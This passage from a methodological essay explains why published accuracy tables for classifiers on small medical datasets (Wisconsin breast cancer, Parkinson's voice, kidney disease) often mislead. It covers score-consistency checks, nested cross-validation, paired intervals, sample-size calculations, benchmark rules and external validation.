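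Cantürk and Karabiber's 57.5% accuracy is 27 points below the new method's, but it was measured on different recordings. Without the majority-class baseline for those recordings, a reader cannot tell whether their method was weak or the task was hard.

Rusz and colleagues used recordings from smartphones, not a sound-treated booth. The table lists their result as "82.4% subject-wise", which could mean that the data were split by subject or that accuracy was calculated over people. If it was calculated over people, the matching figure for the new method is 77.8%, which reverses the order of the two methods. The year is also uncertain, since the reference list dates the paper to 2018.

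**Suppa and colleagues.** This figure is an AUC, which has no fixed relation to accuracy, so 85.2% is neither better nor worse than 84.7%.

The "Typical studies" row describes a group of papers, with no single dataset or method. It supports the paper's warning that recording-wise splits inflate results, but it cannot show by how much.

No other row in the table clearly has the same dataset, split, unit and metric as the new method's row. Omodunbi and colleagues still conclude from the table that their method outperforms conventional methods and is competitive with other properly validated ones.

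### A Wisconsin list

The breast cancer papers at least seem to share a dataset. *Exploring the Best Machine Learning Models for Breast Cancer Prediction in Wisconsin* (Al Mamun, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 12 earlier papers in prose and gives scores for 11 of them. The table lists those scores with the review's file names.

| Best method and year | File | Score | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
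| Feature engineering, 2023 | WBCD | 98.64% average accuracy | Not given |
| Fast learning network, 2023 | WBCD | 98.37% average accuracy | Not given |
| Logistic regression, 2023 | Diagnostic | 99.12% | Not given |
| Random forest, 2022 | WBCD | 96.24% "classification rate" | Not given |
| Support vector machine, 2022 | WDBC | 99.3% accuracy | K-fold |
| Extremely randomized trees, 2022 | "Wisconsin dataset" | 96.77% F1 | Not given |
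| Voting, 2021 | WBCD | 98.24% accuracy | Not given |
| XGBoost, 2021 | WBCD | 99.02% accuracy | Not given |
| Support vector machine, 2021 | WDBC | 99.04% accuracy | Not given |
| Support vector machine, 2020 | WDBC | 99.12% "precision" | Five-fold |
| Voting, 2020 | WBCD | 99.42% | Not given |

WBCD usually means the original file of 699 rows, and WDBC means the diagnostic file of 569 rows. But Al Mamun and colleagues use both names for their 569-row dataset, so a result labelled WBCD could come from either file. The paper that reported the 2021 support vector machine tested several files, and both the best method and its accuracy changed with the file. On the file labelled WBC, the best result was 96.82%, from a random forest.

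Only two rows include the type of validation. The scores are also a mix of accuracy, F1 and "precision". Precision normally means the share of positive predictions that are correct, but here it may mean accuracy.

It is also unclear how they measured their own result, 98.13% for a neural network. They describe both an 80/20 split and k-fold cross-validation. The figure is probably an average over folds, because it cannot be the accuracy on the split's 114 test patients (111 correct is 97.37% and 112 is 98.25%) or on all 569 patients counted once (558 correct is 98.07% and 559 is 98.24%). They give the result "at k=37" and the support vector machine's best result at k=39, so they may have tried many numbers of folds and reported the best.

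The description of the data adds to the doubt because it mentions 16 rows with missing values, which belong to the original file, and features such as blood pressure and cholesterol, which are in neither file. Al Mamun and colleagues limit their conclusion to the four algorithms they tested and do not claim to beat the earlier papers. However, if someone copies 98.13% into another comparison table, the table will omit these details.

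### Checking whether printed scores fit together

Readers can detect some problems without the data or the code. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) starts from the fact that a test set contains whole numbers of patients. If it has p people with the disease and n without, a classifier's accuracy, sensitivity, precision and F1 can all be calculated from just two counts, the numbers of sick and healthy people it classifies correctly.

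The check tries every possible pair of counts and keeps those that reproduce all the printed scores, allowing for rounding. If no pair does, the scores cannot have come from the described test. This conclusion follows from arithmetic, so it has no p-value and chance cannot cause a false alarm. The check cannot show which number is wrong, or whether the error is in the scores or the description of the test.

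*mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) presents free software for checking whether reported scores are consistent with each other. For example, a model that correctly classifies 81 of 100 sick people and 850 of 1,000 healthy people has an accuracy of 0.8464, a sensitivity of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.4894. If a paper reported an accuracy of 0.8474 with the same sensitivity and F1, no pair of counts would produce all three scores.

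The test recordings of Omodunbi and colleagues, 45 from patients and 14 from healthy people, are few enough to check by hand:

1. An accuracy of 84.7% means 50 right answers out of 59.
2. A recall (sensitivity) of 86.7% means that the method identified 39 of the 45 patient recordings.
3. The other 11 right answers must be healthy recordings, which leaves three false alarms.
4. Precision is therefore 39/(39 + 3) = 92.9%.

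The paper reports a precision of 82.2%, which is impossible with 39 correct detections, since eight false alarms give 83.0% and nine give 81.3%. The precision reported for the other five algorithms in the same table is also too low. A separate table of test accuracies for different feature sets includes 82.2%, 82.5% and 83.9%, none of which is possible with 59 recordings. The 84.7% accuracy may still be right, but the other reported figures do not support it.

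Checking the arithmetic can also reconcile figures that seem to conflict. Al Mamun and colleagues list an F1 of 96.77% for the 2022 study of extremely randomized trees, while Saleem and colleagues list an accuracy of 97.36% for the same study. Three errors on 114 patients, with 45 cancers correctly identified, would give both figures. The accuracy would be 111/114 = 97.368%, and the F1 would be 2 × 45/(2 × 45 + 3) = 96.77%. A table that mixed the two metrics would show a gap of 0.6 points even though the predictions were the same.

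Al Mamun and colleagues quote 98.24% accuracy, 99.29% precision and 95.89% recall for the 2021 voting method. If these come from a single set of predictions, they are consistent with finding 140 of 146 cancers and raising one false alarm among about 398 patients. This total is 70% of the 569 patients in the diagnostic file, although the review calls the file WBCD. A 70/30 split would put that many patients in the training set, so the scores may come from cross-validation within the training data.

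Averages over folds are harder to check, because each fold has its own counts. Fazekas and Kovács check them with integer programming, which searches for whole numbers that satisfy a set of equations. They applied it to one of the papers on premature birth in which Vandewiele and colleagues had suspected oversampling before the split. The data have 38 early births and 262 others. There are 918 distinct ways to divide them into five folds, and none can produce the paper's scores. The scores become possible with 244 early births, the number after oversampling. This supports the earlier finding without rebuilding the method.

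In an earlier analysis of about 100 papers on tracing blood vessels in images of the retina, Fazekas and Kovács found that differences in how teams calculated accuracy had affected most of the rankings. The useful part of each image is a disc, but some teams also counted the dark area outside it, which makes up about 30% of the pixels and is easy to classify. A method that is right on 94% of the pixels inside the disc would score 95.8% on the whole image, a gain of 1.8 points from the same output. About 30% of the scores were consistent with neither way of counting. Each of the rest was consistent with only one, so they could correct for the difference and produce a new ranking.

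They also examined ten highly cited papers on skin lesions, seven of which gave enough detail to check. Two passed, three had a few inconsistent scores that might be typing errors, and two had more serious problems. One of those two reported accuracies higher than both sensitivity and specificity, which is impossible because accuracy is a weighted average of the two. Other papers still use these scores for comparison.

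An accuracy that matches a whole number of correct answers is weak evidence that a result is sound, because a split that leaks data between the training and test sets also produces whole numbers. If a paper reports an accuracy without the test set size, there is almost nothing to check.

### Hand's argument about small gains

Even a real difference in benchmark accuracy may not matter in practice. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) argued that simple methods achieve most of the possible accuracy, and that the small gains from more complex methods often disappear in real applications.

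Hand compared linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that draws a straight boundary between classes, with the best published result on each of ten datasets. On the original Wisconsin file, always choosing the majority class gives an error rate of 34.5%, the linear method 3.8% and the best published method 2.6%. The linear method achieved 96% of the best method's improvement over always choosing the majority class. The lowest share on any of the ten datasets was 85%.

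The patients or customers a classifier is later used on will differ from those in the dataset. In Hand's example of bank loans, a decision tree and a linear method were both trained on 2,500 early customers. The tree performed better at first, but its lead faded at around the 40,000th customer. The loans lasted two years, so the bank would not have known the outcomes for its training customers until about that point, and the tree would have lost its advantage by the time the bank could use it.

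Medical data have similar problems. Patients at one clinic differ from those at another in age, severity of illness and how they were referred. Some diagnoses are wrong, or depend on a cut-off that doctors may later change. Hand expected the broad differences between sick and healthy people to carry over to new clinics, but not the fine details that complex methods exploit.

In *Comment*, Friedman (2006) accepted most of these premises but rejected the conclusion that progress was largely an illusion. The number of errors is often what matters in practice. In the Wisconsin example, the linear method makes 46% more errors than the best one, or 12 more per 1,000 samples. Friedman compared this with a post office, where correcting twice as many misread postcodes costs twice as much. Modern methods also have settings that stop them from fitting fine details too closely, so they need not be more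 fragile than old ones.

In another reply, *Comment*, Stine reported having expected a wide range of examples in which complex models failed. Holte (2006), replying in *Elaboration on Two Points*, added evidence in favour of simple rules but described an exception to Hand's argument, a way to compare classifiers when the class ratio and the relative severity of errors are unknown.

In *Rejoinder*, Hand (2006) replied that the disagreement with Friedman was partly a difference in outlook. Small gains can be valuable, for example in medical screening, but only if the people screened resemble those in the data, even when the gains are statistically significant. Hand answered Stine that any single example of failure would prompt someone to build a more complex model that handled it.

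Hand's evidence on change over time came from banking, and Friedman thought such change was less common in science and engineering. The claim that simple methods come close to the best has held up on the small medical datasets. In the 2025 kidney comparison of ten methods, logistic regression was 1.1 points behind the leaders, and in Aziz's 2026 test it beat the random forest. The 1.2-point gap on the Wisconsin dataset may also overstate the benefit of complexity, because Hand took the best result from a search of the literature, and picking the best result favors those that were high by chance.

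### When a table is informative

A comparison table can support a conclusion if the gap is too large for other factors to explain. When methods are tested on separate sets of 114 patients and score in the nineties, gaps of up to about five or six points are within the range expected from chance alone. The accuracies that Saleem and colleagues collected for the diagnostic Wisconsin file span less than four points, so their ranking contains little information. A new method that scored 85% on that file under a similar protocol would clearly be worse than the rest.

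Accuracies are much easier to compare when one team runs every method on the same folds, because this removes most of the differences in protocol and much of the effect of chance. When Yang and Zhao cut the kidney dataset to seven basic features and kept the model and folds the same, accuracy fell by 15 points, so the removed features almost certainly matter.

Such a table can still favour the authors' own method, because they usually know it best and tune it most carefully. Friedman therefore tends to ignore the top performer and look at how the other methods rank, since the authors have less stake in that order. Hand endorsed this and recommended looking for methods that do well across many comparisons, even if they seldom come first.

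A difference in test protocol weakens a comparison less when it is clear which method it favors. Testing on speakers who are also in the training data usually raises accuracy on the voice file. If a method tested only on new speakers scored well above an older one tested with overlapping speakers, testing both the same way would probably widen the gap.

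## How to test whether one method improves on another

Before looking at any accuracy, a researcher who wants to show that a new method is better has to state what the classifier is for and settle on one version of the data file. They then rerun the older methods alongside the new one, with all cleaning and tuning inside nested cross-validation and the same splits for every method. They report the paired difference with an interval and release the prediction for each case. Each step removes a particular error, and most take little beyond computing time.

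### Choosing the unit, the file and the rivals

The unit of analysis should match the intended use, so for a tool that diagnoses new patients, it is the patient rather than the recording. Splitting the data by patient removes the inflation in accuracy that comes from having the same speaker in both the training and test data, but it shrinks the voice dataset from 195 recordings to 32 people. The researcher should also write down in advance which measure will decide the comparison and how large a gain would matter, to avoid picking the most flattering measure later.

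Splitting by the wrong unit can change the ranking of methods as well as their accuracies. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of methods that learn from tables, randomly split two datasets with grouped rows, ignoring the groups. Kendall's tau between the resulting ranking and the ranking from the correct split was only 0.49 for one dataset and 0.60 for the other, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. About a quarter of all pairs of methods swapped order in the first dataset, and about a fifth in the second.

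To make sure every method is tested on the same version of the dataset, the researcher records where the file came from, how many rows it has, which rows they removed, and a checksum, a short code that changes if any value changes. This takes perhaps an hour. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) found in *TabArena* that earlier benchmarks often used one name for versions with different features or even different targets, which made many comparisons between benchmarks invalid. The researcher should also look for duplicate rows, which can end up in both the training and test sets. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) mentions a standard breast cancer dataset with a few identical rows.

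Rerunning the older methods removes the differences in protocol that make accuracy figures copied from earlier papers a poor basis for comparison. This is probably the most laborious part of the test, because old papers often leave out settings or code. If researchers cannot rebuild a method, they should say so in their paper and leave its old figure out of the ranking.

The comparison should include logistic regression with a tuned penalty on the size of its weights, because an untuned version is too easy to beat. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on 94 biomedical datasets. A plain linear model without tuning had an average rank of 15.2, while three linear models with tuned penalties averaged between 10.9 and 11.4. If a new method beats only the untuned model, its advantage may come entirely from tuning.

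A current comparison also needs to include a tabular foundation model, which is a neural network that has been trained on many tables and can make predictions for a new one without further training. Erickson and colleagues found that such models did best on small datasets.

### Nested cross-validation, step by step

With ten outer folds, the procedure on the diagnostic Wisconsin file runs as follows.

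1. Set aside one outer fold of about 57 patients.
2. Divide the other 512 or so into five inner folds.
3. For each candidate setting, fit the filling of blanks, the scaling, the feature selection and the classifier on four inner folds, and score the result on the fifth. Rotate until each inner fold has been scored.
4. Take the setting with the best average score and refit everything on all 512 patients.
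5. Predict the 57 patients once and store the predictions.
6. Do the same for the other nine outer folds.

The 57 patients affect neither the cleaning nor the choice of settings, so this removes both the leakage from preprocessing and the inflated accuracy from tuning on the test cases. That inflation can be large. In *Things to Consider When Automatically Detecting Parkinson's Disease*, accuracy on the test folds was up to 8.46 percentage points lower when settings were chosen on a separate fold instead of on the test folds, although part of the drop may come from having less training data. When the same study replaced all the acoustic features with random numbers and chose settings on the test folds, accuracy still exceeded 72% on a collection of 50 speakers.

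With 50 candidate settings, nested cross-validation trains 10 × (50 × 5 + 1) = 2,510 models for each method, while tuning once on the whole dataset and then cross-validating trains 260. For logistic regression on 569 rows, the extra models should take minutes to train. Computing time grows quickly with slower methods and more data. Erickson and colleagues trained about 25 million models on 51 datasets, which would have taken some 15 years without parallel machines.

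Erickson and colleagues found that replacing the inner folds with one inner split, which saves time, made every model look much weaker. The single split also favoured models that already averaged several predictors.

The selected setting may differ across the ten outer folds, so the resulting accuracy measures the whole procedure, including the tuning. To get a classifier for use, the researcher runs the inner loop once more on all 569 patients.

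On the voice dataset, both loops of nested cross-validation should keep each person's recordings together. This grouping matters more in the outer loop when the goal is to rank methods. *Beyond IID* found that random inner splits left the order of methods unchanged, although grouped inner splits gave better results on average.

### The difference, with an interval

The researcher should test every method on the same outer folds, which can be saved as a list of row numbers. This takes almost no extra work once the older methods are running, and it allows a paired comparison, which removes much of the chance variation that comes from the choice of test patients.

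Suppose two methods go through this procedure on the diagnostic file. Both are right about 546 patients, only the new one is right about 11, only the old one about 6, and neither about the remaining 6. Their accuracies are 97.9% and 97.0%. If b and c are the two counts of disagreement and n is the number of patients, the difference is (b − c)/n, or 0.88 points, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(11 + 6 − 25/569) / 569 = 0.72 percentage points.

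The 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 2.3 points, so the new method is probably no more than half a point worse and could be two points better. This is much more informative than an accuracy of 97.9% in bold. The interval is somewhat too narrow because the classifiers from different folds share training data, so a corrected t-test on the fold differences is a useful check.

The last step is to publish a file with each patient's row number, fold, true class and predicted probability from every method. Readers can then count the errors two methods share, and the next team can make a paired comparison without rebuilding the earlier methods. Erickson and colleagues store predictions for this purpose. Publishing the file takes almost no effort for public data, but a hospital's private data may need a privacy review first.

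### How many patients a one-point gain needs

All of these steps remove bias, but they cannot add patients. The *power* of a test is the chance that it gives a p-value below 0.05 when a real difference of a given size exists, and researchers usually plan for 80%. To detect a rise in accuracy from 97% to 98% on separate test sets, each method needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.97 × 0.03 + 0.98 × 0.02) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800 patients.

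The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate a similar number, about 4,000 images.

If both methods face the same patients, the number depends on how often they disagree. For a gain g and a share d of patients on whom exactly one method is right, it is

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²))² / g².

| Share of patients on whom the methods disagree | Shared test patients needed |
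|---|---|
| 1% (the new method adds no errors of its own) | 780 |
| 2% | 1,570 |
| 3% | 2,350 |
| 5% (the methods share no errors) | 3,920 |

None of the four files is large enough for even the most favourable row of the table. The original Wisconsin file comes closest, with 699 samples, followed by the diagnostic file (569 patients), the kidney file (400) and the voice file (31 or 32 people).

If two methods disagreed on 3% of patients, a study of all 569 patients would have roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting a one-point gain in accuracy. It would have 80% power only for a gain of about two points, from 97% to 99%. In the voice file, each person accounts for three percentage points of accuracy.

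These numbers are lower limits because the formulas treat both classifiers as fixed and ignore the variation from retraining. Some test sets are larger. Among the classification papers that Christodoulou and colleagues examined, a quarter of those with a separate test set had at least 4,970 images in it.

### What several datasets add

Even a clear win on the diagnostic file would apply only to one kind of measurement from one hospital. Most papers claim that their method is better in general or for some class of medical problems. In a test of that broader claim, each dataset is one observation. *TabReliBench* (2026), which assembled 241 datasets to study such questions, notes that more train–test splits make the result on each dataset more precise but do not add datasets.

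The usual approach comes from Janez Demšar's 2006 paper on comparing classifiers over many datasets. For two methods, Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The researcher takes the difference in accuracy on each dataset, ranks the differences by absolute size, and then, for each method, adds up the ranks of the datasets where it was more accurate. If the methods are equally good, the two sums should be similar.

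A method that wins on all four files discussed here would get a p-value of 2/2⁴, or 0.125. Getting below 0.05 requires at least six datasets, even if the method wins on all of them. The two Wisconsin files also come from the same hospital, so they are hardly independent evidence.

For more than two methods, Demšar recommended the Friedman test, which ranks all the methods on each dataset and asks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance allows. A follow-up, the Nemenyi test, shows which pairs differ. With k methods and N datasets, two average ranks must be at least

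q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

apart, where q is 3.16 for ten methods. That is 1.9 places with 51 datasets and 6.8 places with four. Since the largest possible gap between ten methods is nine places, four files can separate only the best from the very worst.

Rank tests have two weaknesses that matter for nearly solved datasets. Ranks do not show how small the differences are, and a high p-value does not show that two methods are equally good. In 2017, Alessio Benavoli, Demšar and colleagues proposed Bayesian tests that address both. The researcher first defines a zone of practical equivalence, such as a difference of less than one point of accuracy in either direction. The test then gives the probabilities that the first method is better by more than this, that the second is, and that the difference lies inside the zone.

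Such a test can support the conclusion that two methods are practically the same, which may well be true of many pairs on the Wisconsin files, but only if there are enough data. As a rough calculation, suppose two methods have equal accuracy on the 569 patients and disagree on 3% of them. The standard error of the difference is 0.73 points. If all differences seemed equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true difference is under one point is about 83%.

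Even a large collection of datasets may not show which method is best. In the biomedical benchmark by Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues, the ten best methods had average ranks between 8.0 and 10.0 over 94 datasets, and no two of them differed significantly.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared the top 20 models on 30 two-class datasets from TabArena. For each of the 190 pairs, Oh checked whether the model with the better average also won on more than 60% of the datasets, whether its lead was more than a fifth of the variation between datasets, and whether the lead would survive the removal of any fifth of the datasets. In total, 61% of pairs failed at least one check. The removal check was failed most often, with the lead reversing in 59% of pairs. This check is severe because it removes the datasets most favourable to the leader. Closely matched models will nearly always fail it, but they are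 also the models that papers most often rank.

Erickson and colleagues are more generous and consider a new model worth publishing if it outperforms the others on at least one dataset, even if it is not the best on average. That standard is reasonable for a paper that claims no more than this, as long as the win is real.

### Which datasets current benchmarks accept

Erickson and colleagues started from 1,053 datasets used in 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They required between 500 and 250,000 training rows, a real prediction task, and a problem suited to a random split. They left out most datasets with features extracted from images or sound, because specialists may now solve those problems directly from the raw data. They also excluded datasets with too little information about their origin, and any that a model could solve perfectly every time.

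For datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows, they repeat three-fold cross-validation ten times and tune with eight inner folds. Each training set then has two thirds of the rows, which is too few for all four medical datasets.

| File | Training rows with three folds | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, original | 466 | Duplicate grades are likely with only ten levels per feature |
| Wisconsin, diagnostic | 379 | Features come from images |
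| UCI kidney | 267 | Little information about its origin; some published scores are 100% |
| Oxford Parkinson's voice | 130 | Several recordings per person; features come from sound |

None of the four is among the 51 datasets. The smallest that Erickson and colleagues accepted has 748 rows.

*Beyond IID* widened the rules in 2026 and accepted 142 of 1,128 candidate datasets. It requires only 100 training rows, so all four files would pass on size. It also uses grouped splits where the application calls for them, so the voice file could be split by person. A dataset must still represent a problem that practitioners would solve in practice with this kind of model, which is harder to argue for the kidney file. To compensate for small size, the benchmark runs three-fold cross-validation 20 times on datasets with fewer than 500 rows.

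Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues included the diagnostic Wisconsin file. By default, they split datasets of more than 500 rows once, with 70% for training, 15% for choosing settings and 15% for testing. That would leave about 85 test patients, so the result on this file alone would be very imprecise. The imprecision matters less when the result is one of 94 in an average. The collection also has a Parkinson's speech dataset, but not the Oxford one, and it doesn't include the kidney file.

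### Patients from somewhere else

Cross-validation can only estimate accuracy for patients like those in the dataset. *External validation* tests a finished classifier on patients from another source. It shows whether the classifier relied on something specific to one clinic, such as its microphone or how it orders tests.

*On the inter-dataset generalization of machine learning approaches to Parkinson's disease detection* (Hireš, Drotár and colleagues, 2023) used four collections of voice recordings to test a deep neural network and a tree-based method with acoustic features. Both performed excellently within a single collection, but their performance fell sharply on the others. Results were also poor when the team mixed the collections.

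*Things to Consider When Automatically Detecting Parkinson's Disease* gives figures for a similar experiment with 91 Spanish and 50 Italian speakers, who all held the same vowels.

| Trained on | Tested on | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Italian speakers | Other Italian speakers | Nearly 100% |
| Spanish speakers | Italian speakers | 83.8% |
| Italian speakers | Spanish speakers | 55.9% |

Always answering "healthy" would be right for about 52% of the Spanish speakers, so the classifiers trained on Italian voices had learned almost nothing that carried over to Spanish ones. The Italian patients had more obvious voice problems, which probably made them easier to recognise whichever group the training data came from. The Italian collection also had fewer recordings to train on. All three figures are the best of several attempts, so typical results were lower.

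To compare two methods on patients from a second hospital, a researcher has to run both finished classifiers on the same patients. Testing only the new one shows whether it works there, but not whether an older method would have done just as well. The main difficulty is getting the data, since the second hospital must measure the same features in the same way and use the same definition of the disease.

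A researcher could run a weaker version of this test on the original Wisconsin file without collecting new data. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists the dates of the file's eight batches, so the researcher could train a method on the 367 cases from January 1989 and test it on the 332 that arrived later. This would show whether the method remains accurate over time, although only for one doctor's grading at one hospital.

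### What the reporting guidelines ask

Two guidelines for clinical prediction models cover much of this procedure. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist of what a paper should report, including how the authors arrived at the study size, how they divided the data between development and evaluation, and which measures they used to assess the models and, where relevant, compare them.

PROBAST+AI helps reviewers judge how far they can trust a model. According to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, it has 16 questions about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Both sets cover the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, and a single "no" is enough to raise a concern. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, the analysis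 questions cover sample size, validation, missing data, leakage and overfitting.

A typical paper on the small datasets would do poorly on several of these questions. But even a paper that did well on all of them could claim an improvement that is within the range of chance, because PROBAST+AI mainly assesses individual models, not the difference in performance between two models.

There is some evidence that papers omit information reviewers need. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, used the older version of PROBAST. According to the review, many of the studies did not report tuning, calibration, decision thresholds or safeguards against leakage, so the newer version would mostly have measured missing information. Many of those studies appeared before the newer version existed, so the omissions don't show how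 well researchers follow it.

### When a point of accuracy matters less

Suppose two classifiers each examine 1,000 samples. The first misses 25 cancers and raises 5 false alarms, for an accuracy of 97%. The second misses 5 cancers and raises 35 false alarms, for an accuracy of 96%. If missing a cancer does as much harm as ten false alarms, the first classifier's errors do 255 units of harm and the second's do 85. The second classifier, though less accurate, does less harm whenever a missed cancer is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

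If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, it makes sense to investigate anyone whose risk of cancer is above 1/11, or about 9%. This works only if the predicted risks are right. A classifier is *calibrated* if, among the people to whom it gives a 10% risk, about 10% have the disease. If a classifier gives a 3% risk to people whose true risk is 12%, they would wrongly not be investigated. Its accuracy at the usual 50% cut-off would not reveal this error, because both 3% and 12% count as "benign".

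Calibration can also affect how methods rank. *Beyond IID* scored its tasks with three or more classes by the quality of the predicted probabilities. Correcting the probabilities after training improved most models but made two worse, so the ranking changed slightly. A paper that reports calibration, false positives and false negatives separately lets a clinic weigh the errors by its own priorities, which may differ from the authors'.

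### What the small files are still good for

Many small datasets were probably never meant for ranking methods. Erickson and colleagues found that many of the datasets they rejected for size seemed to come from textbooks and tutorials. Of the 142 they found dates for, only four appeared after 2010.

The four medical files are still well suited to teaching because they load in a second and contain real measurements. A student can split the voice file by recording, then by person, and see the accuracy drop, or train a classifier on only the pattern of missing values in the kidney file.

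Well-known small datasets are also useful for checking code, because so many people have published results on them. A correct program should get about 97% accuracy with logistic regression on the Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer dataset. If it gets 63%, it is probably predicting "benign" for everyone. If it gets 100% in every fold, the features may include the diagnosis.

A small file can also show that a method fails. If a new method gets 90% on the diagnostic file and logistic regression gets 97% on the same folds, the gap is about 40 patients. Even if the two methods disagree on 9% of patients, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points. An author who claims that the new method works well on small medical tables would have to explain why it does so much worse than a standard method on an easy one.
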